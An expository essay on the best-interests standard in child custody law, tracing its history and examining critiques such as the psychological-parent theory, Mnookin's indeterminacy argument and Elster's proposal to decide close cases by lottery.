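# The best-interests standard, its indeterminacy, and the harm threshold as an alternative

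## Who decides for a child, and how best interests became the test

Under the best-interests standard, whoever decides for a child should choose what is best for that child, all things considered. American judges apply it when separating parents both want custody, and doctors, social workers and courts appeal to it when they think a parent has chosen badly. Critics have argued since the 1970s that the standard often does not determine a single answer. Many of them would let outsiders override a parent only when the parent's choice carries a significant risk of serious harm, a rule called the harm threshold. This rule is narrower than the best-interests standard, but whether it is also clearer is still disputed.

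### Why parents decide

The law leaves nearly all decisions about a small child, such as the choice of school, bedtime and dentist, to parents. Minors in the United States generally cannot give legally binding consent to medical treatment, so a parent gives or withholds it for them. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, offers four reasons for deferring to parents. First, most parents care about their children and know them better than any outsider does, so they tend to decide well. Second, when family members' interests conflict, parents are often better placed than strangers to weigh them. Third, parents should be free to pass on their own values. Fourth, families need some freedom from intrusion to function as families.

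These reasons support different amounts of authority. If parents decide only because they are likely to choose well, their claim to decide ends whenever someone else would clearly choose better. If they have some right to raise children according to their own values, or if family life needs privacy, they may sometimes be entitled to make a choice that is less than best. *In Defence of the Best Interest Standard*, an article on surrogate decisions in medicine, accepts the argument from parents' likely skill and rejects the arguments from parental rights and family privacy. That position leads naturally to holding parents to best interests, while accepting either of the other arguments provides part of the case for a harm threshold.

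Everyone in this debate accepts that parental authority has limits. Under the doctrine of *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the state may protect people who cannot protect themselves. The US Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), noting that a state may require school attendance and restrict child labour whatever the parents want. But the state usually bears the burden of justifying its intervention. Mnookin (2014), in *Child Custody Revisited*, calls this starting point "family autonomy", meaning that power over children belongs in private hands unless the government can justify taking it. The opposite starting point would be state paternalism, under which the state has primary responsibility for children and gives it to families when there is good reason to.

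### Three settings for a dispute

The most familiar dispute is a private one between separating parents, who have equal claims to a child who cannot live full-time with both. The court cannot leave things as they were, because the household is breaking up. *Defining 'Best Interest'* (Newman, 2003) defends the standard in these cases on practical grounds. Courts need some test, because the divorce forces a choice even when the case is close, and doing what is best for the child seems a reasonable way to choose. Once the judge has ruled, the state's involvement normally ends.

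A child protection case sets the state against a parent, usually over abuse or neglect. If the state fails to make its case, the child stays at home by default, which is an acceptable outcome. If the state succeeds, the child may go to foster carers she doesn't know, and officials may supervise the arrangement for years. Mnookin argues that no single set of standards and procedures can serve both divorce and child protection cases, since a standard that merely makes a divorce unpredictable can, in a child protection case, let officials intervene in homes where they shouldn't.

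Doctors come into conflict with parents when a parent refuses treatment that the doctor thinks the child needs. Treating without consent is a battery in American law, so a doctor who cannot persuade the parent must either accept the refusal or ask the state to step in, typically by taking temporary custody on grounds of medical neglect. These cases are therefore legally similar to child protection cases, but they feel quite different at the bedside because the parent is often devoted. As Diekema points out, Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their child may sincerely believe that the child's salvation is at stake, and so think they are acting in the child's best interests.

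### The father's right

Before the child's welfare became the test for custody, English common law entitled the father to custody unless someone showed him to be physically or mentally unfit. Moskowitz (1978), in *Divorce-Custody Dispositions*, explains that lawyers regarded this right as the counterpart of the father's duty to support his children. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist whose commentaries became the standard account of English law, wrote of "the empire of the father" and said that a mother was entitled "to no power, but only to reverence and respect".

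In 1804, for example, a Mrs de Manneville told the Court of King's Bench that her husband had taken their infant from her by force. The judges had the child brought before them, found that it was in no danger, and returned it to the father because he had the legal right to custody and had not abused that right.

That case makes English law look more rigid than it was. Abramowicz (1999), in *English Child Custody Law, 1660-1839*, notes that King's Bench had no power to change who held custody. The Court of Chancery could do so, acting for the Crown as *parens patriae*. It heard the de Manneville dispute the same year and widened its own discretion over fathers. Abramowicz traces that discretion to a 1660 statute that let fathers appoint guardians for their children by will. Chancery judges first supervised those guardians, and later reasoned that a father was a sort of guardian too and could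 be supervised as well. Judges had been intervening for decades by the time Parliament gave mothers certain custody rights in 1839.

### Fault, welfare and the preference for mothers

American courts never applied the father's right so strictly. Some instead gave the children to the spouse who was not to blame for the marriage's failure. The theory, which Moskowitz finds in an 1864 treatise, was that a person who behaves well in one domestic relation will behave well in another.

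Best interests gradually displaced both rules in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Lawyers usually cite *Chapsky v. Wood*, an 1881 Kansas Supreme Court case that arose from a dispute between a father and an aunt. The girl's parents had given her to her aunt, Mrs Wood, in early infancy. When the girl was ten and her mother had died, her father sued to get her back. The court refused, holding that a parent's right to a child is not like a property right and that "the paramount consideration is, what will promote the welfare of the child?" In *Finlay v. Finlay* (1925), a New York court held that the judge acts as *parens patriae*, free to do whatever is best for the child.

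The test was very open-ended as written, but judges soon applied it by assuming that young children belong with their mothers, which became known as the tender-years doctrine. *From the Rule of One to Shared Parenting* connects the doctrine to industrialisation, which sent men out to earn wages and left the home as the woman's "separate sphere". A Missouri court wrote in 1938 that there is "but a twilight zone between a mother's love and the atmosphere of heaven". California provided by statute that, other things being equal, a child of tender years should go to the mother. A father who wanted custody generally had to prove the mother unfit.

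Historians of the subject put these stages in slightly different orders. Moskowitz says the preference for mothers grew out of best interests, while Mnookin places it before the modern, neutral version of the standard. The two accounts are compatible because, for several decades, judges professed best interests but mostly decided by presumption. A presumption is a result that a court must reach unless someone proves a listed reason against it.

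Two states, Ohio and Utah, tried letting the child decide. For years Ohio allowed any child of ten or more to choose a parent, unless that parent was unfit through "moral depravity, habitual drunkenness, or incapacity". Litigants soon disputed what counted as unfit and whether the court should examine fitness before or after the child chose. In 1946 the legislature raised the age to fourteen and dropped the definition of unfitness. Utah also set the age at ten, but with no fitness test, and its supreme court upheld a child's choice in 1963. The chief justice thought that children over ten have "pretty good sense". A dissenting colleague predicted that children would choose on a whim, or be coerced or bribed with gifts. Utah's legislature gave the decision back to judges in 1969.

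By then the preference for mothers was failing as well, though California kept its statutory version until 1970. Mnookin attributed the decline to no-fault divorce, changing ideas about the roles of the sexes, and the women's movement. No-fault divorce also undercut the old practice of rewarding the innocent spouse, since a divorce no longer required a guilty one. These changes left courts with the best-interests standard and nothing to specify what it required. Ellsworth and Levy (1969) had already surveyed custody cases and commentary and found almost everyone unhappy with the prevailing doctrine and nobody confident of improving it much.

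The discarded rules were predictable. A lawyer in 1804 could tell Mrs de Manneville how King's Bench would rule, and a lawyer in 1938 could tell most fathers of toddlers that they were unlikely to win custody. The father's right was predictable because it left out the child's welfare almost entirely, and the preference for mothers because it assumed in advance that the child was better off with the mother. Later critics had to find a rule that was both predictable and good.

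### Section 402 of the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act

The neutral version of the standard got its best-known wording from the Uniform Marriage and Divorce Act, a model statute that a national commission drew up in the early 1970s for states to adopt if they wished. Section 402 requires a court to determine custody in accordance with the child's best interests and to consider all relevant factors. Kentucky enacted the section, and the state's supreme court set out the text in *Moore v. Moore*. It names five factors:

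- what the parent or parents want;
- what the child wants;
- how the child gets on with parents, siblings and anyone else who matters to the child's interests;
- how well the child has settled at home, at school and in the community;
- the mental and physical health of everyone involved.

Section 402 also bars the court from considering conduct that does not affect a would-be custodian's relationship with the child. This was a deliberate break with deciding custody by fault. As late as 1956, an Ohio trial court found a mother unfit because of her adultery and refused to let her fourteen-year-old live with her, though the child had chosen to. Under section 402, the adultery would count only if it had affected her relationship with the child.

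The list does not rank or weight its five factors, and it is open-ended, since they are only examples of "relevant factors". In a contested divorce the parents' wishes are not much help, because each parent wants custody. Schneider (1991), who defends a good deal of judicial discretion, notes in *Discretion, Rules, and Law* that few states adopted the Act but that its custody provisions reflected standard American law. Mnookin (1975), in *Child-Custody Adjudication*, attacked this kind of law as indeterminate. Later practice has, if anything, made it harder for judges to simplify the decision by fixing on one factor and ignoring the rest. Scott and Emery (2014), in *Gender Politics and Child Custody*, cite a Minnesota statute that forbids this, and appellate rulings elsewhere that treat too much emphasis on any one factor as an abuse of discretion.

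### Guiding a decision and taking it away

Suppose a town has two primary schools, one decent and one clearly better. A mother sends her son to the decent one because it is on her way to work and his sister already goes there. If only the boy's interests counted, the better school may well be the best choice, but hardly anyone would say the town should overrule his mother and move him.

The two questions call for different kinds of principle. Guidance principles help a decision-maker choose, while intervention principles are used to judge when someone else may take the decision away from them. The terms go back to the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who worked on patients unable to decide for themselves. In *Deciding for Others* (1986), which dealt with elderly patients, they separated the principles that guide a surrogate from those for choosing the surrogate. They developed a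 general theory of such decisions in a book of the same name (1989). Writers on paediatric ethics now routinely use both terms, and *Guidance and Intervention Principles in Pediatrics* even argues that no single principle can serve both purposes.

The best-interests standard causes trouble when people use it both to guide parents and to decide when the state may overrule them, without noticing the difference. Buchanan and Brock define acting in someone's best interest as promoting that person's good *maximally*. This is demanding but intelligible as advice to a parent. If it were also the threshold for state intervention, it would justify overriding every parent who picks the second-best school, and most parents would fail to meet it.

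The problem is much less acute in a divorce. The parents have deadlocked, so the judge must decide in their place and needs guidance to do so. The judge is not correcting a decision that one person had the authority to make. An objection to best interests as a ground for removing children from their homes or compelling treatment may therefore not apply to its use between divorcing parents, and vice versa.

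### Mill's harm principle

Many proposals for a harm threshold borrow from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, physical or moral, is not reason enough.

Mill excluded children from this protection because he meant it for adults with mature faculties, so a child's unwillingness is no objection to compulsory schooling or unpleasant medicine. To apply the principle to paediatrics, as Diekema does, a writer has to treat the parent as the person whose liberty is at stake and the child as one of the "others" whom the parent might harm.

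### What "indeterminate" means

A standard is indeterminate when applying it correctly to the known facts does not show which option to choose. People often use the word for two other complaints, which have different remedies.

One problem is vagueness. The phrase "tender years", for example, plainly covers a two-year-old and plainly excludes a sixteen-year-old, but a nine-year-old is a borderline case. A legislature can eliminate borderline cases by naming an age, as Ohio did in its rule about children's choices, though the age may be arbitrary.

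The other is that a standard may be merely hard to apply, a problem that better evidence would help with. If a rule gave custody to whichever parent had done more of the daily care, there would be a right answer in most families, but the judge might not find it, because the parents tell different stories and nobody else was in the house. Scott and Emery describe a parent who has seen firsthand that the other took little interest in the child but cannot get this across to a court.

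Neither cure works on a truly indeterminate standard. For example, a boy may be closer to his mother, while his school and friends are all near his father's house. Even if the judge believes every witness and every word of the statute is clear, Section 402 makes both considerations relevant without providing a way to weigh them against each other. Scott and Emery call such factors incommensurable, and they discuss this difficulty under the heading of verifiability, alongside the privacy of family life. That grouping is a little unfortunate because it suggests that perfect information about the family would solve the weighing problem, when it might not.

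As Schneider reports, the political scientist Jon Elster argues that for a decision to have a determinate answer, one generally needs to know all the options, all the possible outcomes of each, the probability of each outcome, and the value to attach to it. In custody cases, he thinks, only the options are known. Missing values make a standard indeterminate in the sense just described. Missing predictions fit that sense slightly less neatly, because how a child will turn out is a question of fact. They still count as indeterminacy, because no witness knows that fact and no inquiry could establish it in time, so the known facts leave the choice open.

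How much discretion a judge has also depends on the case. If one parent is violent and the other is not, the best-interests standard gives an immediate answer. But when both parents are adequate, a judge can consult all the relevant law and still be free to decide either way. Schneider, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, calls this discretion in the strong sense.

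## The psychological parent and the least detrimental alternative, 1973

Section 402 lists five factors and lets a judge consider others. In *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, Goldstein, Freud and Solnit (1973) wanted judges to ask mainly which adult a child already depends on from day to day, and to decide quickly. Joseph Goldstein taught law at Yale, Albert Solnit was a child psychiatrist there, and Anna Freud was a child psychoanalyst in London.

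Lawyers quickly took up Goldstein, Freud, and Solnit's ideas. Taub (1984) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Goldstein, Freud, and Solnit's Proposals* that their influence on child welfare law "would exceed any academician's wildest expectations". According to the jacket of their 1996 volume, reproduced in Wiener-Rogers Law Library's *The Best Interests of the Child* (2015), more than a thousand custody cases had cited their standard since 1973. That count comes from the publisher, and judges may have cited the standard without following it.

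### Who counts as a psychological parent

A psychological parent is the adult who meets a child's emotional needs through daily "interaction, companionship, interplay, and mutuality". A blood tie is neither necessary nor sufficient. Goldstein, testifying for a father in one custody trial, explained that this adult need not be there every hour but must be someone the child can turn to in need, and a source of affection and control. Batt (1992) notes in *Child Custody Disputes and the Beyond the Best Interests Paradigm* that, on this view, a biological parent who is physically absent tends to become a stranger.

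Goldstein, Freud and Solnit believed that normal development depends on keeping a child's tie to the psychological parent intact. They thought that a child who loses this tie may grow up mentally ill, dependent on society or criminal, and that younger children are at greater risk.

The psychological-parent principle protects birth parents who are raising their own children, because removing a child would break her tie to them. But once a child has lived elsewhere long enough, the principle protects whoever has been looking after her, whatever the reason she left home.

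### The three guidelines

The first guideline is that a placement should safeguard the child's need for *continuity of relationships*. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit thought that court-ordered visits, as well as moves, disrupt continuity, because a child has trouble keeping up ties with two psychological parents who are on bad terms. A visiting parent, they wrote, has "little chance to serve as a true object for love, trust and identification".

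Placements should also reflect the *child's sense of time*. A wait of a few months that an adult can tolerate may seem endless to a toddler. *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* therefore proposed that courts treat every disputed placement as an emergency. In a divorce, the judge would decide custody in a separate proceeding without waiting for the property settlement, and appeals would move much faster than usual.

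The last guideline concerns the *limits of law and prediction*. A court can recognise a relationship or break one up, but it can't manage one. Solnit (1984), in *Psychological Dimensions in Child Placement Conflicts*, gives the example of a Connecticut commissioner who was the legal guardian of more than 3,000 children and could not supervise the care of each. No one can foresee in detail how a child's character will develop, either. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit did trust a few short-term predictions. They thought a court could usually identify the psychological parent, and that someone with an existing affectionate tie to the child was a safer choice than a newcomer of equal or greater promise.

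They concluded that custody awards should be final and unconditional. A parent who lost could not reopen the case by showing that circumstances had changed, and the parent who won would decide whether the other could visit. They reasoned that any condition or right to reopen the case leaves the child unsure where she will live. Batt says many scholars, lawyers and judges found this position astounding because they regarded visits and later changes of custody as ways of serving the child.

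### Why "least detrimental"

Goldstein and his co-authors proposed replacing "best interests" with the *least detrimental alternative*. They defined it as the placement and placement procedure that maximise a child's chance of being wanted and of keeping a continuous relationship with at least one adult who is, or will become, her psychological parent. Under their standard, the judge must work on the child's timescale and rely only on short-term predictions.

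They dropped "best" partly because it seemed grandiose. A child whose family has broken up, they reasoned, has already lost the best outcome, and the court is choosing among what remains. They also thought courts had often used "best interests" to serve the adults. Strauss and Strauss, in a review also titled *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child*, agreed that talk of best interests was "camouflage" for rules that mostly served the competing adults. Solnit adds that adults tend to keep a child waiting while they look for the ideal placement, and that the wait does damage.

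The authors made the child's interests paramount "once, but not before" her placement is officially disputed, so the new standard was never meant as a test for ordinary parents. The least detrimental alternative is a guidance principle, as defined earlier, for a court that already has to choose. The authors set out their grounds for state intervention separately, in a 1979 book.

### A four-year-old in foster care

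Suppose a girl goes into foster care at age two because her mother falls seriously ill and has no family nearby. The mother recovers and asks for her daughter back when the girl is four. The foster parents want to keep her.

Under the continuity guideline, the foster parents are the psychological parents, since they have cared for the girl daily for two years. It makes no difference that the mother did nothing wrong. Those two years are half the girl's life, so the court should not spend another year on trial visits and reports. It also shouldn't try to predict which home would suit her better at fifteen, or send her back on condition that her mother keeps seeing a doctor. She stays with the foster parents permanently, and they decide whether her mother may visit.

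The result would be the same under the time limits in Goldstein and his co-authors' 1979 book. According to Taub, they thought that once a child under three had spent one year with the same caretakers, her ties to her absent parents should no longer be presumed stronger. For a child of three to five, the period was two years. The girl has been in care long enough under either limit. Several model statutes from that time would let her mother rebut the case for ending her parental rights by showing that she and her daughter were still close, but Goldstein and his co-authors allowed rebuttal only for some children over five.

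In a 1974 California case, *In re B.G.*, neighbours wanted to keep two children whose mother sought custody. Santa Clara University's *The Best Interest of the Child* reports that the state supreme court let them do so only if living with the mother would be "detrimental" to the children, and that the trial court then found that it would. Taub observes that some courts came to treat breaking a psychological bond as detrimental in itself, so they used a test meant to favour parents to look for the psychological parent again.

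The mother can object that the child welfare agency helped create the facts that now count against her. The New York Coalition for Families, a group of child welfare professionals, social workers and lawyers, made this charge in the mid-1970s. In its statement *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child Is Being Used to Legitimize*, it argued that the book helped justify a foster care system that broke up poor Black and Hispanic families. The group wrote that agencies put city children in rural and suburban foster homes that their parents could not afford to visit, and told the children that the foster mother was their new "mommy". Martin Guggenheim, a law professor whose views Taub summarises, argued that parents without money are the most likely to hand over a child in a crisis. He favoured returning removed children home even after long absences.

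The authors could answer that the girl's attachment to her foster parents is just as real however unfairly it came about, and that she shouldn't suffer for the agency's conduct. That is a strong argument about what to do with this girl, but a weaker defence of the general rule, because other mothers will hear of the case and may refuse temporary help that their children need. Taub points out that the authors also wanted fewer removals, which might have kept this girl out of care. But a court can adopt their rule about when to keep a child in a foster home without adopting their limits on when to remove her from her own home.

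### What the evidence on separation supports

The case for leaving the girl where she is depends on how much a second separation would hurt her. Waters and Noyes (1984), in *Psychological Parenting vs. Attachment Theory*, trace the authors' answer to Sigmund Freud's idea that people have a fixed stock of mental energy, or libido. An infant supposedly invests nearly all of it in one person, so losing that person is devastating. By 1984 many researchers preferred the account of John Bowlby, a British psychoanalyst who dropped the energy model. In his account, an infant uses familiar adults as a secure base, exploring away from them and returning when frightened or tired. This doesn't limit an infant to one adult, and studies of infants with their mothers and fathers found that they usually formed several attachments.

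The 1973 book also cited studies, published between 1943 and 1962, that linked early separation to crime, depression and personality disorders. Researchers often began with troubled adolescents or adults and asked about their childhoods, which leaves out everyone who lost a parent and did fine. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 children, 100 lose a parent early. Five of those 100 become delinquent, as do ten of the other 900. A third of the delinquents lost a parent early, but 95 per cent of the children who lost a parent early never became delinquent. Early loss still raises the risk in this example, but by far less than a researcher who interviewed only the delinquents might suppose.

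Such studies also do not show that the separation itself caused the harm. Waters and Noyes draw on a review by the psychiatrist Michael Rutter, who compared children who had lost a parent to death with children of divorce. If losing a parent caused delinquency, both groups should have shown it, but the bereaved children were only slightly more delinquent than average. Rutter concluded that family discord caused much of the damage. He also distinguished breaking a bond from never having formed one. An adult's inability to feel guilt or form close ties was associated mainly with having had no chance to form an attachment before the age of three.

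The girl has probably formed bonds with both her mother and her foster parents, so Rutter's review gives no reason to expect that going home would leave her unable to love anyone. How upset she would be depends largely on how the move is made, including whether her mother and the house are familiar to her. Regular visits beforehand would help, but Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would let the foster parents refuse them. None of this shows that she should go home. Waters and Noyes accept that courts shouldn't break bonds casually, that repeated moves are harmful, and that a child's sense of time matters. They think Goldstein and his colleagues often reach the right decision for the wrong reasons, and they worry that judges will turn clinical advice into rigid rules.

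Solnit's 1984 paper restates the theory without answering these criticisms point by point. He acknowledges that the position includes two "value preferences": that the law should intrude on families as little as possible, and that the child's interests should come first once a family has stopped functioning. A reader can accept both without accepting the psychoanalytic idea of libido. In *Psychological Parenthood*, Alstott, Dailey and NeJaime (2022) argue that American law still separates children from their closest caregivers and that this harms their development, with disproportionate effects on Black, LGBTQ and low-income families. They keep the older claim that separation does harm, but write of caregivers in the plural.

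### The second parent and the final order

The book explicitly discusses disputes between two psychological parents, so the frequent criticism that it forgets the second parent isn't quite fair. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit doubted that a child could go on benefiting from both parents if they were hostile to each other. Peggy Davis, a New York family judge, recalls in *Use and Abuse of the Power to Sever Family Bonds* that many of the book's ideas impressed her when she took the job. According to Taub, Davis's cases later suggested to her that many children need lasting ties to their biological parents and can fit several parent figures into their lives. David Fanshel, a social work expert, concluded that a child can have one permanent home and still see other people who matter to her.

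Most courts handling divorces agreed with Fanshel. They went on ordering visits by the parent without custody, and increasingly by grandparents and step-parents. The Colorado Court of Appeals (2004) even used the idea of the psychological parent to keep a second parent in a child's life. A girl's legal mother wanted a parenting plan that would reduce and then end the girl's time with a woman named McLeod. McLeod was not a biological or adoptive parent, but the girl had regarded her as a parent almost from birth. The court upheld an order that the two women share parental responsibilities, partly because losing McLeod might harm the girl emotionally. Under the 1973 proposals, the legal mother could have ended the visits if she had custody.

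Judges also declined to make custody orders final. Wexler (1985), in *Rethinking the Modification of Child Custody Decrees*, found that every state let courts change them, usually after a substantial change in circumstances. Only a few states had ever had a stricter rule that allowed changes only by consent or on proof of serious harm to the child. Wexler thought courts had become too willing to reopen cases. In her example, a divorced father remarries and wins custody from the mother, largely because he now has a settled household and she has a boyfriend. She wanted firm limits on such changes because children and the parent they live with need time to adjust after a divorce. Her argument supports much of Goldstein, Freud and Solnit's case for stability, but it doesn't require denying the other parent a legal right to visits.

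Finality can also lock in an advantage gained through delay. In *Painter v. Bannister*, an Iowa case that Batt examines at length, Harold Painter sent his young son Mark to the boy's grandparents after a car crash killed Mark's mother and sister. When Painter remarried and asked for Mark back, they refused. A trial judge ruled for the father in 1965, but Mark stayed with his grandparents during the appeal, and in 1966 the Iowa Supreme Court let them keep him. The court gave great weight to a psychologist who called the grandfather Mark's "father figure". Three years later Mark visited his father in California, where a court awarded the father custody and the grandparents did not object. The authors' demand for speed would shorten such appeals, but whoever has the child would still benefit from the time an appeal takes.

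### Is "least detrimental" more determinate than "best"?

Calling the standard "the least detrimental alternative" doesn't by itself change which placement it selects. Let *W* be how well a child can expect to do in a given placement, and *N* how well she would have done had her family stayed together. The detriment of the placement is then *N* − *W*. Since *N* is the same for every placement, the least detrimental placement is always the one with the largest *W*, which is also the best one. A judge who can't tell which of two homes is better for a child therefore can't tell which is less detrimental.

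The guidelines do make a difference, because they limit what the judge considers. Under best interests, the court in the foster case would have to weigh the girl's bond with her foster parents against her mother's love and her family history, with no agreed way to weigh them. The guidelines put the bond first and discard most long-range predictions, so the case has an answer. Like the old father's right, the 1973 rule is predictable because it leaves things out, but it at least considers one important part of the child's welfare.

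The point at which a foster parent becomes a psychological parent remains somewhat vague. Legislatures can remove the vagueness by setting a period, but Taub's survey of ten model statutes shows how arbitrary the choice is. Nine would have allowed a court to end parental rights after a child had spent six months or a year out of the home, and they differed on the age at which a year was enough.

The difficulty is deeper in an ordinary divorce because, according to Waters and Noyes, a child will be attached to both parents unless there has been abuse or gross neglect. They report that establishing whether a young child is attached to a particular adult takes nine to twelve hours of observation and still requires a good deal of clinical judgement. They knew of no sound way to tell which of two attachments is stronger once a child is past infancy. So the question of who is *the* psychological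 parent often has no correct answer in the cases where judges most wanted help.

*Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* anticipates cases in which two psychological parents are equally suitable for the child's immediate needs. Its standard then calls for "a quick, final, and unconditional disposition to either of the competing parents", which a judge could satisfy by drawing lots. The book rejects further inquiry because it takes time and the child suffers while it goes on. This is persuasive when the parents are equal, since there is no difference to find. But a judge may not know that they are equal without looking, and if one of them is a good deal worse, a few more weeks of inquiry could spare the child years in the wrong home.

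## Mnookin's argument that best interests is indeterminate, 1975 to 2014

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit wanted judges to rely on a few short-term predictions because they distrusted all the others. Two years later the law professor Robert Mnookin examined what a judge would have to know to properly apply the best-interests standard, which courts were actually using. He concluded that in most contested cases nobody knows enough to predict which placement will be best. Better predictions wouldn't solve the problem, because people disagree about what "best" means.

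### What the judge would have to know

Mnookin treated the custody decision as a problem of rational choice. The judge starts with the options, such as having the child live mainly with the mother or mainly with the father. For each option, the judge estimates how probable each possible outcome for the child is and puts a number on how good that outcome would be. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the products gives the option's expected value. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

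To estimate the probabilities, a judge needs facts about the family and a theory of child development to make a forecast from them. Schneider reports Mnookin's view that judges often lack information about "even the most rudimentary aspects of a child's life". They also lack the theory. Psychologists in 1975 had several competing accounts of human behaviour, based on very different ideas of human nature, and did not agree on which was right. Even a well-supported theory might not have been enough, because the standard requires a forecast about one particular child, who may not turn out like most children.

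The judge also has to decide how much each outcome matters, and better psychology wouldn't help with that. For example, a court must decide whether to care more about the next two years of a child's life or the next twenty, and whether to prefer a happy child or a virtuous one. Custody statutes list considerations without weighting them, and Mnookin saw no consensus in American society that could supply the weights. International law has the same gap. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child treats best interests as a core principle, but Buss (2025), in *How Do We Decide What Is in Children's Best Interests?*, observes that many of the rights and values in the Convention conflict with one another.

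David Chambers, another law professor whose work Schneider summarises, agreed that "best interests" has no objective content in the way distance or mass does. He thought judges could rely on the child's own values. If the child was too young to express a view, the judge would choose the placement that most children in a comparable position experience more positively, "now and in hindsight". This gives the judge a definite question. But a child may be happier now in a home she will later wish she had left, and the judge would still have to weigh the short term against the long term.

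### Two homes

An invented example shows how much depends on the missing values. A court must place a boy in one of two homes, and it has reliable scores out of ten for how warm his life would be in each home and how much he would achieve there.

| | Warmth | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Home A | 8 | 5 |
| Home B | 6 | 8 |

Let *w* be the weight on warmth, somewhere between 0 and 1, so that achievement gets the remaining 1 − *w*. The totals are then:

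- Home A: 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w*
- Home B: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

Home A scores higher only if 5 + 3*w* is greater than 8 − 2*w*, which means *w* must exceed 0.6. A judge who sets *w* at 0.7 chooses Home A, by 7.1 to 6.6, while one who gives the two considerations equal weight chooses Home B, by 7 to 6.5. Section 402 does not fix *w*, so both judges have followed the law, and an appeal court would have no ground for saying which was mistaken.

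If Home B had scored only 4 for achievement, Home A would be the better choice at every weight. The values matter only because each home is better in some respect, which Mnookin thinks is true of many private disputes.

If the legislature fixes *w* at 0.65, Home A wins by 6.95 to 6.70. But its score of 8 for warmth is a forecast. Suppose the mother in Home A has a history of depression. The home rates 9 for warmth if she stays well and 5 if she relapses, and a psychologist puts her chance of staying well at 75 per cent. The expected score is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5, which is 8. If her true chance is 60 per cent, the expected score falls to 7.4, Home A's total falls to 6.56, and Home B wins. Probably no one could reliably tell a 75 per cent chance from a 60 per cent chance for one woman over the rest of a childhood.

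Because the homes' totals were only a quarter of a point apart, a forecasting error that leads to the wrong choice arguably does little harm. But this doesn't address the disagreement about values. Someone who cares only about warmth thinks Home A is better by two points, while someone who cares only about achievement thinks Home B is better by three, so each would see the other's choice as a serious mistake.

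### Why custody is an odd job for a court

In most trials, the court determines what somebody did, such as whether a driver ran a red light, and applies a rule about that conduct. In a custody case under best interests, the judge instead evaluates the parents as people and predicts how the child will do with each of them. Mnookin calls such a standard "person-oriented" and thinks it largely relieves the judge of a special duty that normally comes with adjudication, the duty to justify the decision.

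It also makes earlier decisions less useful, because a ruling about a different child with different parents is little guide to this one. Courts seldom learn how the earlier child fared, so they can't easily tell which rulings were good. Without usable precedents, courts may treat similar families differently. The judges who disagreed about the two homes might sit in neighbouring courtrooms, and neither has to state a value for *w*. Mnookin worried that judges would rely on unstated, perhaps unconscious, predictions and preferences that nobody could question.

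### Different rules for divorce and for child protection

Mnookin thought some custody cases were determinate because people who disagree about what is best for a child still largely agree about what is very bad. If one placement carries a substantial short-run risk of serious harm, especially irreversible harm, and the other doesn't, the judge can choose without making long-term predictions. He defined these easy cases narrowly, as those in which only one claimant is both well known to the child and no danger to her.

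Proposals for a harm threshold depend on something like this claim, because they assume that outsiders can recognise serious harm more reliably than they can identify the best option. But the claim does not settle some cases. Mnookin points out that a neglected child's home is usually far from ideal, but moving her to foster carers she has never met can also expose her to serious risks. The judge then has to compare two dangers, which may again require forecasts.

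Mnookin wanted separate rules for private disputes and child protection cases because an indeterminate standard does different damage in each. In a divorce, it makes the result hard to predict and gives the judge broad power that appeal courts can barely review.

In child protection, a court is supposed to enforce minimum standards of parental behaviour. If it asks instead what would be best, a caseworker who values achievement highly could conclude that the boy should leave Home A, where his mother is raising him adequately, for a foster family in Home B. Once he is in foster care, the same vague standard makes it hard to hold the officials in charge of him accountable. Mnookin therefore wanted a much stricter test for removal, based on immediate and substantial danger to the child's health.

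For private disputes he proposed three rules that he considered determinate enough to use:

- A court should not give custody to anyone who would endanger the child's health, judged by the minimum standards of child protection.
- It should prefer a psychological parent to any claimant who is not one, including a biological parent.
- Subject to those two rules, it should prefer a "natural" parent, by which he meant a biological one, to other people.

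These rules would settle many disputes between a parent and an outsider, but they don't help in an ordinary divorce, where the mother and father are both biological and psychological parents and neither is dangerous. Mnookin mainly wanted the legal process to encourage such couples to reach their own agreement.

The two kinds of case also overlap, because a guardianship or adoption case can involve a private dispute, a question of child protection, or both. For this reason, the rule against endangering the child's health brings a child protection standard into private disputes.

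Constitutional law has since moved in a similar direction. Mnookin hardly discussed the Constitution in 1975, but Buss (2014), in *An Off-Label Use of Parental Rights?*, calls later Supreme Court decisions on parental rights an "unanticipated doctrinal antidote" for the problem he identified. According to a summary of her argument in Duke Law School's *Abstracts and Papers*, these decisions still concern what is good for children but leave less of that judgement to the individual judge.

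### Tossing a coin

Karl Moene suggested at a research seminar in Oslo in the 1980s that if nobody can say which parent would be better for the child, a court might as well choose at random. Elster (1987) took up the idea in *Solomonic Judgments* and restated the case in *Taming Chance* (1987), a pair of lectures about lotteries.

Elster agrees with Mnookin that courts usually lack the probabilities and values they would need, except in a small number of cases where neglect, abuse or psychiatric disorder shows that one parent is clearly unfit. This indeterminacy is enough to make a lottery permissible, but his main argument for preferring one is that the inquiry itself may hurt the child. Contested custody cases usually make the parents more hostile to each other, which he thinks has a "devastating impact" on the child's welfare. He calls this "process damage". He leaves out the burden on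 the parents and the courts, because he doesn't think it should stop a court from doing what is best for the child.

Whether the inquiry is worth it depends on three quantities. Suppose that one home is better for the child by *d* points, that a full inquiry would identify it with probability *q*, and that the inquiry costs the child *c* points. A coin picks the better home half the time. The inquiry therefore helps her only if:

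(*q* − ½) × *d* > *c*

With *w* fixed at 0.65, the two homes in the earlier example differed by 0.25. Even an inquiry that always picked the better home would gain the boy only 0.125 of a point on average, and months of fighting between his parents could easily harm him more than that. If one parent is violent and the homes differ by 5 points, an inquiry that is right 90 per cent of the time gains him 2 points on average, so it is probably justified even if it causes a good deal of upset.

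A court doesn't know *d* before it investigates, so Elster's exception for clearly unfit parents would require a preliminary hearing. A parent who otherwise faces a coin toss has a strong motive to allege abuse at that hearing. If parents fought there instead, the lottery would spare children much less.

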